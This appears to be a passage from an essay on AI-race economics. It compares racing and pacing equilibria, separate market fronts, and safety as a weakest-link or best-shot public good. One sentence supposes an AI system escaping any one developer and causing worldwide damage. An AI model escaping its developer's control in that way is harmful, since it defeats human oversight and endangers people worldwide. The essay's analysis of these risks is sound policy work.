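In the hypothetical example with 400 at stake, developers only take value from each other. If progress also creates value, less rivalry doesn't always mean less racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms. Each firm's progress raises its own profit at rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$. A safety threshold rises at speed $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

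*Racing* means always advancing at top speed. *Pacing* means that, once level at the threshold, both firms advance only as fast as safety does. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant $\lambda$ above the threshold, the result depends on two cutoffs:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both are equilibria.
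- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

A smaller $\beta$ is a natural way to represent separate fronts, which Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss. A rival's progress in video harms a company that sells coding tools less than a rival's progress in coding would. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, $g$ is one half and $\lambda$ is 0.6. With $\beta$ at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms could settle into pacing. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the lower cutoff rises to 0.75 and permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The upper cutoff doesn't depend on $\beta$, so separating the fronts never helps rule out racing.

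This happens because a firm that paces gives up profit growth. When a rival's progress does little harm, both firms can grow quickly together, so they give up more by pacing. The same is true when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the risk lies between the two cutoffs, firms can then keep pacing only if each learns of the other's advances soon enough. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 in the example, the longest delay in learning at which they can keep pacing falls by about a third when $\beta$ drops from 1 to 0.5.

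*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite effect in a model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The states compete for a single victory, and a safe loser keeps more of its value when the winner's advantage is small, so a mutual pause holds more easily. Racing is most tempting when the two states are almost level.

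The disagreement is about why developers hurry. If they mainly fear that a rival will take their customers or win a decisive prize, separate fronts should slow them down. But separate fronts remove little of the reason to hurry if each new AI model would earn about as much without a rival. AI developers probably have both motives, and none of these theoretical models measures their relative strength.

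Labs in Gan's model respond to better safety by racing harder, whereas faster safety progress makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When the threshold moves faster, firms give up less by pacing because they can advance faster without crossing it. If $g$ rises from one half to three quarters, a risk of 0.6 exceeds both cutoffs at either value of $\beta$, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

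### Why separate fronts may not stay separate

A specialist that does well shows its rivals how much its front is worth. OpenAI, for example, shifted towards coding after Anthropic succeeded there. A division of the market that lowers race pressure one year may therefore increase it the next. Developers who expect this have less reason to move chips to safety work, because they may soon need them to defend a front.

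The relief is also smaller if one front matters much more than the others. Suppose automated AI research accounts for 44% of the 400 at stake, as in the earlier example of a developer unsure whether that front would decide everything. The two developers securely divide the other fronts, such as coding and video, and keep competing only over AI research. Their safety spending then rises from about 17 units to 31, but each developer's spending on AI research, the most dangerous front, also rises from 37 units to 69.

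This assumes the developers can hold their other fronts without spending anything. If those fronts need upkeep, less of the budget is free for safety or AI research. The result also depends on how quickly extra safety work loses its value. A developer that sees no use for more than 17 units of safety would put the rest into AI research.

### Whose safety work protects whom

Because safety work can protect people and companies that didn't pay for it, Blomquist and colleagues treat AI safety as a public good. In their account, a company pays the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so it does too little and hopes that others will do more. How much one developer's extra work helps depends on how all the developers' efforts combine.

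In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that individual efforts can combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city's defences. If the strength of a wall depends on the builders' total effort, anyone's work helps. If attackers will enter at the lowest point of the wall, only the lowest section counts, and defence is a *weakest-link* good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, defence is a *best-shot* good.

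These terms mean something different in Kovenock and Roberson's survey, where a contestant with a weakest-link objective must win all of its own fronts. In Hirshleifer's use, the links belong to different people, so a developer could be excellent at every kind of safety and still be in danger because another developer is careless.

Suppose two careful developers raise their safety spending from 17 units to 29 because they have stopped competing with each other, while a third keeps spending 5. If safety is a weakest-link good, everyone has 5 units of protection both before and after the change. The careful developers then have a reason to cut back to 5, because spending more than that adds no protection. Safety would be close to a weakest-link good if an AI system could escape from any one developer and do worldwide damage.

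Adding developers makes a weakest-link good harder to provide, because one of them is more likely to find safety expensive or care little about it. Varian shows that reliability in the weakest-link case depends on the person with the lowest benefit relative to cost. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of being careless, the chance of at least one careless developer would be 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. A market with many separate fronts could therefore be less safe even if each specialist felt less pressure to race.

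Many AI hazards probably aren't pure weakest-link cases. In Gan's model the labs' hazards add up, so each careful lab reduces the total. If two of the three labs followed the common rule and the third kept half its chips in research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 39%. That is well below the 75% in a full race, but more than six times the risk when all three follow the rule.

The best-shot case is more favourable to specialisation. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour in models and publishes it, everyone can use it, and a second team that finds a worse method adds nothing. A specialist with secure profits could pay for that work even if its rivals did none. Varian finds that the person with the highest benefit relative to cost makes the whole contribution and the others free ride. In the example, the best defence would grow from 17 units to 29, but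 the other developers could stop spending on safety and use those chips to race. A shared method also reduces the danger only from developers who use it, so for hazards that any one developer can cause, safety still depends on the least careful one.
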